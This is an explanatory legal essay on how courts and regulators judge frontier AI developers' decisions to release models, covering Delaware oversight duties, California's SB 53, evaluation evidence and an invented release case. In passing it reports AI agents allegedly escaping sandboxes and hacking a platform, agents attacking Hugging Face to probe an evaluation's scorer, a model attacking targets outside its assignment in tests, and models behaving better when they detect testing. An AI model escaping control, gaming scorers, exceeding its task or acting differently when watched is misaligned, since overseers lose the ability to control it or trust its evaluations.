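# How Courts and Regulators Judge Frontier AI Developers' Decisions to Release Models

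## Which decisions are judged, and by what kinds of standard

A release decision is a company's decision to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model available to people outside the company. The release decisions with the largest stakes are made by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, carry out research and operate computers with little supervision. Someone could use the same abilities to break into a hospital's network. When harm follows a release, a court or a regulator must decide whether the company acted acceptably in taking the risk.

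In the United States, release decisions are mostly judged after the fact. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls regulation before release "anemic" and concludes that, until this changes, frontier development will largely be governed by tort law, the mainly judge-made law under which injured people claim compensation. Courts have had few chances to apply it to AI models. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over harm to a teenager, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury considered the company's conduct.

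### The decisions open to challenge

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can harm people outside the company before any release. Developers use their strongest models internally mainly to speed up AI research, and also to test other models for safety. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four nonprofit groups, alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction, escaped from protected environments within OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another organisation's online platform. It also alleges that OpenAI discovered the attack only days later. No court has ruled on the allegations. A legal test that applied only once a model was sold or published would not cover such an event.

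California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, covers internal use separately from deployment (AGORA policy database, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. But it also requires large developers to describe how they review risks and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

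Many developers release a powerful model in steps. Staged access widens the group of users over time, while structured access gives different users different capabilities at once. In 2019 OpenAI released the smallest version of its language model GPT-2 and held back the larger ones because it feared misuse. Anthropic combined two levels of access in June 2026. Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that the company restricted the model Mythos 5 to selected users and offered the public Fable 5, a locked-down version designed to block malicious use. An early stage often has a defensive purpose, since operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. A challenge to staged access can concern whom the developer admitted, how it checked them, or how soon it widened access.

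General release usually means access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Because users don't get a copy of the model, the developer can watch for suspicious requests, ask for proof of identity, retrain the model to refuse certain tasks, and cut off customers. These protections fail fairly often. Ramakrishnan cites a report in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. But the developer can still correct mistakes after launch, and a court can examine the developer's conduct both before and after it.

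Publishing a model's weights removes that possibility. Weights are the numerical values, adjusted in training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and, with modest technical skill, train away its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor what people do with them. Testing before publication may also miss some of the model's abilities, because the most effective ways of drawing them out may be discovered only later. Ramakrishnan weighs these risks against real benefits. Independent researchers can inspect the inner workings of a published model, which they generally cannot do through an API, and publication may reduce a few large companies' control over the technology. Theft of the weights creates much the same danger as publication, but the decision open to challenge is then the developer's choice of security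 measures.

A developer that keeps control of a model also continually decides to leave it running. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o drew up a roughly 25-day schedule for stopping her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she died on 12 February 2026, one day before OpenAI withdrew the model from its consumer app. The claims are unproven, and the timing alone does not show that OpenAI had ignored a warning. A plaintiff who challenges the decision to keep a model available has to show what the company knew and when.

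### The record each decision leaves

A court examining a release works largely from the developer's own documents. The most useful is often the safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards must come before deployment, because the company wrote it before it had a particular launch to defend. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Nine of the policies set out when or how often the developer must run evaluations, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. A lawyer can show a breach of these more easily than a breach of qualitative thresholds, which Microsoft uses on the ground that the science of risk assessment is still young.

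For a general release, the relevant documents are the developer's framework, its test results and the system card, a public document that describes a model, its tests and its safeguards. SB 53, in AGORA's text, requires a large developer to report, at or before deployment, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as that report. The developer may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but must keep the full version for five years. It must also publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, so a court should be able to tell which version applied on the day of a release.

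Internal deployment leaves much less public evidence. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The statute exempts these summaries from the state's public records law. Staged access produces user lists, terms of access and comments from early testers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, nearly all of the evidence dates from before the release, because the developer sees little of what happens afterwards. Keeping a model available produces usage logs, complaints and incident reports. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

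Board papers (the minutes and briefings directors receive) can exist for any of these decisions. They are private, and an opponent usually obtains them only through litigation or a shareholder's legal right to inspect company records. They matter most when the directors are the defendants.

### Four disputes over one release

The same release can give rise to four different lawsuits, and a developer's side can win one and lose another on identical facts.

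Plaintiffs who sue directors claim that the directors wronged the company. Shareholders usually bring these derivative suits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, not to the people the model hurt. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* covers a recent example, in which the plaintiff alleges that the directors of Google's parent ignored signs of unlawful training on creative works, images and voiceprints. That case concerns copyright and biometric privacy, but a suit over an unsafe release would take the same form. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so they can also take action against directors when a charity is involved, as at OpenAI, whose controlling shareholder is a nonprofit foundation.

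Injured people sue the company itself and ask for compensation. Some are users or their families, like Wan's parents, and others may never have used the model. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit by James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. The article also describes a suit by the widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A hospital that lost its computers to an AI-assisted attack would be in a similar position. In these cases courts judge the company's conduct towards outsiders, and the quality of the board's discussion is at most evidence.

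Regulators and other public enforcers sue a company to punish it or change what it does next. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* summarises the main American cases. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September, the attorney general asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a motion still pending in mid-November. Eight states filed their own suits in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

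The nonprofit groups' November suit against five developers fits this pattern only loosely. The plaintiffs are private organisations, but they want a court order stopping further development of the most advanced models, which is much closer to what a regulator would seek than to what an injured person would. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, they argue that the companies know they have no reliable method of controlling their systems.

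Sometimes a developer objects to a government's decision. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an export-control directive on 12 June 2026, three days after the public launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described the order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Officials were concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the method narrow and said, in a statement that appears in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt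 all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Schenck reported that access returned on 1 July.

If a developer challenged such an order in court, the judges would ask whether the department had the legal power to make it, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. They would not decide afresh whether the release had been wise. Lawyers call this judicial review, a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully. In that strict sense, the term covers only a company's challenge to a regulator. Here it means any court's examination of a decision to release a model, use it internally or keep it available, including in a shareholder's suit or a hospital's claim for damages.

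### Conduct, review and proof

The difference between a standard of conduct and a standard of review helps to explain why the outcomes differ. A standard of conduct is what the law requires of a person who is about to act, such as taking reasonable care. A standard of review is how closely a court examines the decision afterwards. In an ordinary injury case the two are nearly the same, because the developer must take reasonable care and the jury decides whether it did. In company law they differ more. Directors should prepare and deliberate with care, but a court hearing a claim for damages against them will generally intervene only if they fell very far short, so a board can win even if it took less care than it should have.

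The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In most civil cases, the plaintiff must show that their account is more likely than not to be true. This can decide a case about an AI model, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it trained and tested the system. Ramakrishnan proposes that where a model has clearly malfunctioned, courts should let the plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would change only what a plaintiff must produce to show a breach, not the standard of reasonable care.

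The main standards run from great trust in the decision-maker to none.

| Standard | What the court asks | Where it usually applies | Room for the developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Did the directors decide without a conflict of interest, in good faith and on adequate information? | Shareholders against directors | Very wide; a bad decision can stand |
| Gross negligence | Was the departure from reasonable care so marked that it came close to indifference? | Claims that directors failed to inform themselves; some injury claims | Wide |
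| Reasonable care | Would a reasonable developer in the same position have acted this way? | Injured people against the company | Limited; the developer's reasons are evidence |
| Strict liability | Did the activity or product cause harm of a kind for which the law imposes liability without fault? | Injured people against the company, in certain classes of case | None |

Directors who were grossly negligent in informing themselves lose the protection of the business judgment rule, so the rule and gross negligence often apply together. Strict liability is the most demanding standard because care is no defence, though a court applying it may examine the release decision less closely than a court applying a reasonable care standard. Ramakrishnan argues that, under existing law, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. State courts have not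 settled whether a model counts as a product. If it does, the partly strict rules of product liability would apply.

Statutory duties are hard to place in the range. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. A court enforcing that duty would compare what the company did with the framework, and might never consider whether the company's choice was reasonable.

### An invented release

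The following facts are invented, and they provide a common case for comparing the standards.

A frontier developer worth $5 billion has a safety framework that requires six weeks of dangerous-capability evaluations before release. These test whether a model can help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack. The company runs two weeks of them. An evaluator objects in writing, the board sees a one-page summary, and the company releases the model. The remaining four weeks would have cost $40 million and cut the chance of a $20 billion harm from 1.0% to 0.6%. After the release, a customer uses the model to disable hospital networks.

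No real developer could state those probabilities so exactly, and the experts on each side of a trial would dispute them. Fixing them shows how each legal standard applies to the same information, including the comparison of costs and risks that courts make in negligence cases. The potential harm is four times the company's value, so its own assets could not cover a judgment for the full amount.

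## Good faith in the decision to release

Good faith concerns a decision-maker's state of mind. Directors act in good faith when they honestly try to do what their position requires. How well they do it is a question of care, so a board can decide carelessly and still act in good faith. The hypothetical developer's directors may have read their one-page summary, sincerely believed that two weeks of tests were enough, and made a mistake that more careful directors would have avoided.

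Honesty alone is not enough for good faith either. Suppose the developer's chief executive had told the evaluators to stop sending her results. After the attack on the hospitals, she could truthfully say she had believed the model was safe, but only because she had arranged not to find out otherwise. Delaware courts find bad faith when directors consciously stop monitoring and so keep themselves from learning of risks.

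Delaware's view matters because its law governs directors' duties at the many large American companies incorporated there, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In 1986 the state's legislature passed section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law. *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (2009) explains that the section lets a company's charter free directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, but not for disloyalty, acts "not in good faith" or knowing violations of law. Many companies, perhaps most, adopted such a clause. Their shareholders can't recover damages from directors for carelessness, even gross negligence, and usually have to show bad faith if there was no conflict of interest.

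### What counts as bad faith

Directors most plainly act in bad faith when they intend to harm the company, but that will seldom be why they release a model. They also act in bad faith when they knowingly break the law, even if they expect the company to gain more than it would pay in fines. In the *Massey Energy* case of 2011, which followed a mine explosion that killed 29 people, shareholders alleged that the chief executive had knowingly flouted safety laws to cut costs. The court found it reasonably conceivable that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith.

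Directors can also act in bad faith by deliberately disregarding a duty they know they have. The Delaware Supreme Court addressed this in 2006 in a suit over the roughly $130 million that Disney paid its departing president. Its opinion, which Open Casebook reproduces, describes "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities" as more culpable than simple inattention. Gross negligence alone is not bad faith. A director who skims a safety report may be grossly negligent, but one who knows she must read it and decides not to is acting in bad faith.

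### The duty of oversight

Shareholders most often allege conscious disregard when something has gone badly wrong inside a company and the directors did not stop it. These are called Caremark suits, after Caremark International, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. In 1996 a Delaware judge approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, because he saw little evidence against them. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system, and that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith.

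The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The board had a compliance department and received regular reports from it, and the court upheld the dismissal of the claim against the directors. Under *Stone*, directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. The court treated the duty as part of loyalty, so a charter clause cannot excuse a breach.

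No oversight claim had much success in the Delaware Supreme Court until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak killed three people and, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, forced Blue Bell to recall every product and lay off over a third of its workers. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no process for the full board to discuss food safety. The court called food safety one of the company's central compliance issues and let the suit proceed. Managers had regularly briefed the board on operations, and the company had nominally complied with federal food rules, but the court held that neither fact showed that the board itself had a system for monitoring safety (Gibson Dunn, 2019).

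Boeing's board faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software that relied on a single faulty sensor had pushed both planes' noses down. Shareholders alleged that none of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. They also alleged that the audit committee, which handled risk in general, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the aircraft's development and its grounding. Morgan Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, held in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) that the shareholders had adequately alleged both a missing reporting system and a failure to respond to the first crash as a warning. She dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to sue the officers itself.

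The suit against Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company. Boeing also created a board committee on aerospace safety. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and this time Zurn dismissed the case. Her opinion in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) describes a very different board, one that discussed safety at every meeting and whose new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's own reports, including one that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete and that efforts to stop this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn concluded that management was working on the problem and that nothing in the reports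 required the board to step in.

Under the 2026 opinion, a warning counts as a red flag only if the directors saw it, the need to act was so clear that ignoring it implied conscious disregard, and the warning pointed to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Reports of loose debris in aircraft did not meet this test because the shareholders never linked the debris to the missing bolts.

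### Why oversight claims rarely succeed

The main obstacle is proving what directors were thinking, because *Stone* requires that they knew they were not doing their job. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) points out that courts usually have to infer that knowledge from external evidence. Even an ineffective response to a warning is evidence of effort, so it tends to help the directors.

Procedure makes these claims harder to bring. Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must first show that its board cannot fairly decide whether to sue. They usually need specific facts suggesting that at least half of the directors face a substantial risk of liability, before they can question witnesses or demand most internal documents. They can inspect some board papers in advance, but full minutes often help the board defend itself. Meeting this requirement is only the first stage. In a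 September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman wrote that an $8 billion suit against Meta's leaders was perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company director to reach trial. The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day.

More Caremark claims have survived dismissal recently. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* (Bonadurer) describes one from September 2025 about drug-safety compliance. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, the lawyers Yim, Cohen and Weiden say they think the 2026 Boeing ruling suggests a return to the older, stricter approach to these claims. They also note that Boeing's board had spent years overhauling its safety systems and that the blowout caused only minor injuries. An AI developer could rely less on the ruling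 if its board had done much less and its model had disabled hospitals.

### Lawful but dangerous conduct

A developer can release a very dangerous model without breaking any law, so it matters whether directors' duty of oversight covers lawful risks. Delaware courts have mostly said that it does not. In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn distinguished the risks inherent in a company's business, which directors may weigh, from compliance with the law, which they have no discretion to breach. She cited a 2022 decision in favor of the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge in that case wrote that no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that might. The SolarWinds decision is probably the closest precedent for a model release that leads to a cyberattack.

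The rule has some gaps. Zurn quoted one definition of a red flag as a sign that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which could include a disaster that involved no lawbreaking. *Marchand* also suggests that following a regulator's rules does not excuse a board that has no system for monitoring the company's main safety risk. But Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulation, so neither case settles what a board must do about a danger that no regulator covers. A board with no reporting on dangerous capabilities would be in the weakest position, while one that was warned of a lawful risk and chose to accept it would probably avoid liability.

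*Splitting Caremark* (2026) proposes explicitly separating operational risk from legal risk. Directors would owe a duty of care to monitor operational risks, but a charter could still excuse them from damages for breaching it. A separate duty of obedience would require systems for complying with the law, even laws marginal to the business. Under this scheme, directors would rarely have to pay damages for a lawful but reckless release.

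California's SB 53 makes the distinction less important for the largest developers because it legally requires them to follow their own safety frameworks. A board that learns the company has skipped a test in its framework is therefore learning of a possible breach of law, even though no statute required that particular test. The duty applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Sarah Abrams, head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty. She expects the statute's required disclosures and whistleblower protections to supply evidence for oversight suits.

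No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk when Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) published *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* in May, and none appears to have done so by late November. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera expects courts to keep the existing standard and look for new kinds of proof. He writes mainly about companies that use AI to monitor themselves, and argues that directors should react to signs that the monitoring system is failing. The same reasoning fits a developer's safety tests, because an evaluator who objects that the tests were too short is telling the company that its results may not reveal a danger.

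On the invented facts, a shareholder would struggle to show that the board had no reporting system, since the company had a framework, evaluators and a summary for directors. The more promising claim would be that the directors ignored a warning, and the outcome would depend on what the one-page summary said:

- If it left out the shortened tests and the evaluator's objection, the directors never saw a red flag. An officer who removed the objection could still be liable, because Delaware has extended the duty of oversight to officers since 2023.
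- If it reported that the company had run two of the six required weeks, and SB 53 applied, the directors approved the release knowing of a likely breach of law. That is the strongest version of the claim.
- If it reported the same thing but SB 53 did not apply, the directors could say that they had weighed a business risk.

The subject of the objection also matters. An objection that the company had cut short its tests for cyberattacks would closely match the harm to the hospitals, while one about biological weapons might not.

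### California's good-faith exception

SB 53 uses good faith more narrowly, as part of an exception to its rules against misleading statements. The statute bars every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. These rules don't apply to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the ..." (California Legislature, *California § 22757.12*, 2025).

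The word "and" makes this exception much stricter than Delaware's test for directors, because a statement must be both sincere and reasonable. Suppose the invented developer's system card states that the company completed all the evaluations its framework requires. The employee who wrote this may have sincerely believed it, but the test schedule would have shown that four weeks were missing. A court could easily find the statement unreasonable, and the company would then lose the exception. It would also lose the exception if the statement was reasonable but the employee knew it was false.

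The exception in SB 53 applies only to the ban on misleading statements. The duty to comply with the framework has no similar exception, so a company could describe its shortened tests honestly and still be in breach for having shortened them.

### Sincere judgment and pretext

Courts look for pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one, by comparing what people said with what they did and when. Regions Bank's directors lost a motion to dismiss in 2025 on this kind of evidence. They had not ignored warnings that the bank was breaking the law, but they took a year and a half to end the practice. According to Yim and colleagues, the court read the delay as a way to give the bank time to plan how to replace the revenue. The court found this enough to support an inference of bad faith.

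#### Departing from a framework

The hypothetical developer left its framework unchanged but didn't follow it. A memo written before the launch, explaining why two weeks of tests covered the abilities that mattered, would suggest sincere judgment, as would a written reply to the evaluator from someone with the relevant expertise. Sincerity would be much harder to infer if executives had set the launch date first, or if the technical explanation appeared only after the attack. Companies have to consider costs, so saving $40 million is not in itself an improper motive, but it would be evidence of pretext if the company gave the saving as its reason in internal messages and told the public something else.

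Directors who knew that SB 53 required the tests cannot defend themselves by showing that they sincerely believed it was safe to skip them. They would have a better argument if the framework was ambiguous and they honestly believed, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, that two weeks of testing satisfied it. Delaware courts do not infer bad faith from an honest mistake about what the law requires.

The developer could instead have amended the framework to require only two weeks. SB 53 allows this and gives the developer 30 days to publish a justification, so the public explanation could come after the release. An amendment that applied to a single model and came days before its launch would look much like a departure from the framework. One that followed months of internal discussion about testing methods, and lengthened some other tests, would be easier to defend.

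#### Relaxing safeguards because a rival lacks them

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard prevents little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The argument against it is that each company can cite another's lower standards to justify lowering its own, so protections can decline step by step across the industry.

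If a developer's framework lets it relax safeguards once a rival has released a comparably dangerous model, a developer that does so is following its framework, and the dispute would be about whether the clause's conditions were met. The best evidence of good faith would be the developer's own tests showing that the rival's model gave attackers comparable help. The developer should also have relaxed only the safeguards that the rival's release had made pointless. If staff started looking for a suitable rival after their own model had failed a test, a court could reasonably suspect that the comparison was an excuse.

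#### Dropping a pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Changing a voluntary policy is not in itself bad faith, and Anthropic made this change publicly, which counts against concealment. But the public announcement does not show that the published reasons were the real ones. The best evidence of Anthropic's actual reasons would be drafts and board minutes, especially if they showed whether it expected a particular model to trigger the old pledge soon. A court might also ask when the company decided to abandon the pledge. If executives had privately given it up months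 earlier but kept citing it to customers or lawmakers, those statements could have been misleading even if the later revision was sincere.

#### Racing because rivals are worse

Some leaders may believe that releasing first is safer because otherwise a less careful company will set the industry's norms. This belief is hard to test and supports what the company's investors would want anyway, but that doesn't prove it is insincere. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, also have to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, so judging what is safer for the world is a proper part of their work.

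A leader who sincerely believes she is racing for safety's sake should be willing to act on that belief even when it puts her at a disadvantage. Evidence of sincerity would include whether she had studied rivals' safeguards before calling them worse, written down what would change her mind, and used an earlier lead to spend more time on safety. Her response to a credible offer from rivals to slow down together would be especially informative, because the argument for racing mostly disappears if the others stop. If she refused the offer without examining it, she would have trouble defending the claim that she was racing only for safety.

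Even sincerity would not protect a director who knowingly broke the law. Under the reasoning in *Massey*, directors are disloyal to a Delaware company if they deliberately make it seek profit by breaking the law. No court has considered a director who broke a safety law because she thought doing so would make the public safer, but Delaware's rule against knowing violations has no obvious exception for that motive.

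## What a developer must know before it releases

In Delaware company law, directors make an informed decision if they consider all the material information reasonably available to them before deciding. *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* takes this definition from *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 case about the sale of a company. Information is material if it would matter to a sensible person making the choice. Because the information only has to be "reasonably available", directors don't have to learn what nobody can find out, or spend without limit to learn slightly more. Whether a decision was informed doesn't depend on how it turned out.

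### Van Gorkom and reliance on experts

Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars. In September 1980 the investor Jay Pritzker offered to buy it for $55 a share and gave the company three days to accept. The shares had traded between about $24 and $39.50 over five years. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for that Saturday without telling the directors its purpose. An hour beforehand, he told most of his senior managers, who strongly opposed the sale. He then spent 20 minutes describing the terms to the board. The directors had no written summary and no study of what the company was worth. They relied solely on Van Gorkom's account and approved the sale after two hours, according to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*.

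In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors personally liable for gross negligence, although nobody had accused them of bad faith. Justice Horsey explained for the majority that they had not asked how Van Gorkom arrived at $55, and that no emergency forced them to decide that day. The directors pointed out that the offer was far above the market price, but the court answered that this could not show the price was fair unless they also knew what the company was worth. Similarly, if a board hears that a model refused 95% of harmful requests, it can't judge that figure without knowing which requests the testers tried and how a determined attacker's requests would differ.

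Directors now rarely pay damages for this kind of failure, because most charters exempt them. But a charter cannot exempt officers in a suit brought on the company's behalf. A chief executive who kept an evaluator's objection from the board could therefore be liable for gross negligence even if the directors were not.

Few directors could check a model's evaluations themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law lets them rely in good faith on company records, reports from officers and employees, and outside experts. To rely on an expert, directors must also believe that the advice falls within the expert's professional competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). Directors who meet these conditions are, in the statute's words, "fully protected".

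The protection in section 141(e) has limits. Trans Union's directors could not use it because neither Van Gorkom nor his finance chief had properly studied the price, and the court held that reliance must be in good faith and not blind. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an earlier round of the Disney litigation, the court added that expert advice does not help directors who miss an issue so obvious that overlooking it is grossly negligent in itself. Uebler (2020), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that directors with a personal interest in a decision should have the same protection, which suggests that a director who stands to profit from an early launch can't count on it now. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned that even conscientious directors might be less than "fully protected". Section 141(e) also covers only directors, so it gives the company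 no defence against a claim by a hospital.

For AI, the competence condition is the most difficult. An evaluator can competently report what a model did in a test, but it is much less clear that anyone can competently estimate the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe. Directors who treat such an estimate as a measurement may be relying on expertise that doesn't exist yet.

The invented developer's board had more information than Trans Union's, since it received a written summary and the company had run some tests. But the company had decided in advance, in its framework, that it needed six weeks of testing, which is good evidence that the missing four were material. The company could also have obtained the missing information for $40 million. If the summary hid the shortfall, section 141(e) would probably protect the directors, unless they had reason to suspect it. If the summary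 disclosed the shortfall, they should have asked what the missing tests covered and why the evaluator objected. A court might not find that failing to ask was gross negligence, but minutes that recorded no questions would be uncomfortably similar to Trans Union's.

### What the evidence can show

Dangerous-capability evaluations are most informative when the model succeeds. If it breaks into a replica of a hospital's network, it has that ability. If it fails, the developer knows only that these testers did not get it to succeed with the tools and time they had. Even a success leaves out much of what a board needs to know, such as how many people would try the attack and how well hospitals would defend themselves.

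Some tests can also no longer measure the strongest models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A board that relied on this measure could not tell whether its new model was slightly or far more capable than the last one. METR's tasks measure general ability rather than danger, but any test has the same defect once the best models pass nearly all of it.

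Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that this had become more common. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. This mainly undermines tests of behaviour. Tests of skill are less affected because a model cannot display a skill it lacks, although it could conceal one it has.

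A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't always behave better. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents could hardly have pursued that aim without treating the exercise as a test.

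Outside testers bring different methods and usually have less to gain from an early launch. But they depend on the developer for access and time, and they may test a different version from the one the public gets. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release and without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software supply chain. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. This is strong evidence that the newer model was more inclined to overstep, but it doesn't show how often the released product would do so with its classifiers on.

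The institute reported these results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. A court would want to know when OpenAI received them. If OpenAI received them after the launch, they could not have informed the decision to launch, but they would be relevant to the decision to keep the model available.

Staged access lets a developer watch real people use the model, including in ways that no tester thought of. But early users are usually few, and the developer has often chosen them because it trusts them. Even a trial with no serious misuse is weak evidence about rare events. If a developer monitors *n* independent sessions and finds no serious misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For ten thousand sessions, that limit is 0.03%, which could mean 300 cases of serious misuse a week if the model handles a million sessions a week. The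 calculation assumes that monitoring catches every case and that later users resemble the early ones, and both assumptions are doubtful for a public launch.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They describe several arguments, including that the model cannot cause a given harm, that controls around the model would prevent it, and that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm. Each argument needs different evidence. Capability tests can support a claim of inability, but once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, the developer has to prove that its controls work.

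Writing the argument out makes gaps easier to see. The invented developer would have had to explain why two weeks of tests were enough when its framework required six. But the people who write a safety case often want a particular answer. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had treated the work as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming a new model is safe because its previous models caused no disaster.

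### The testing of GPT-4o

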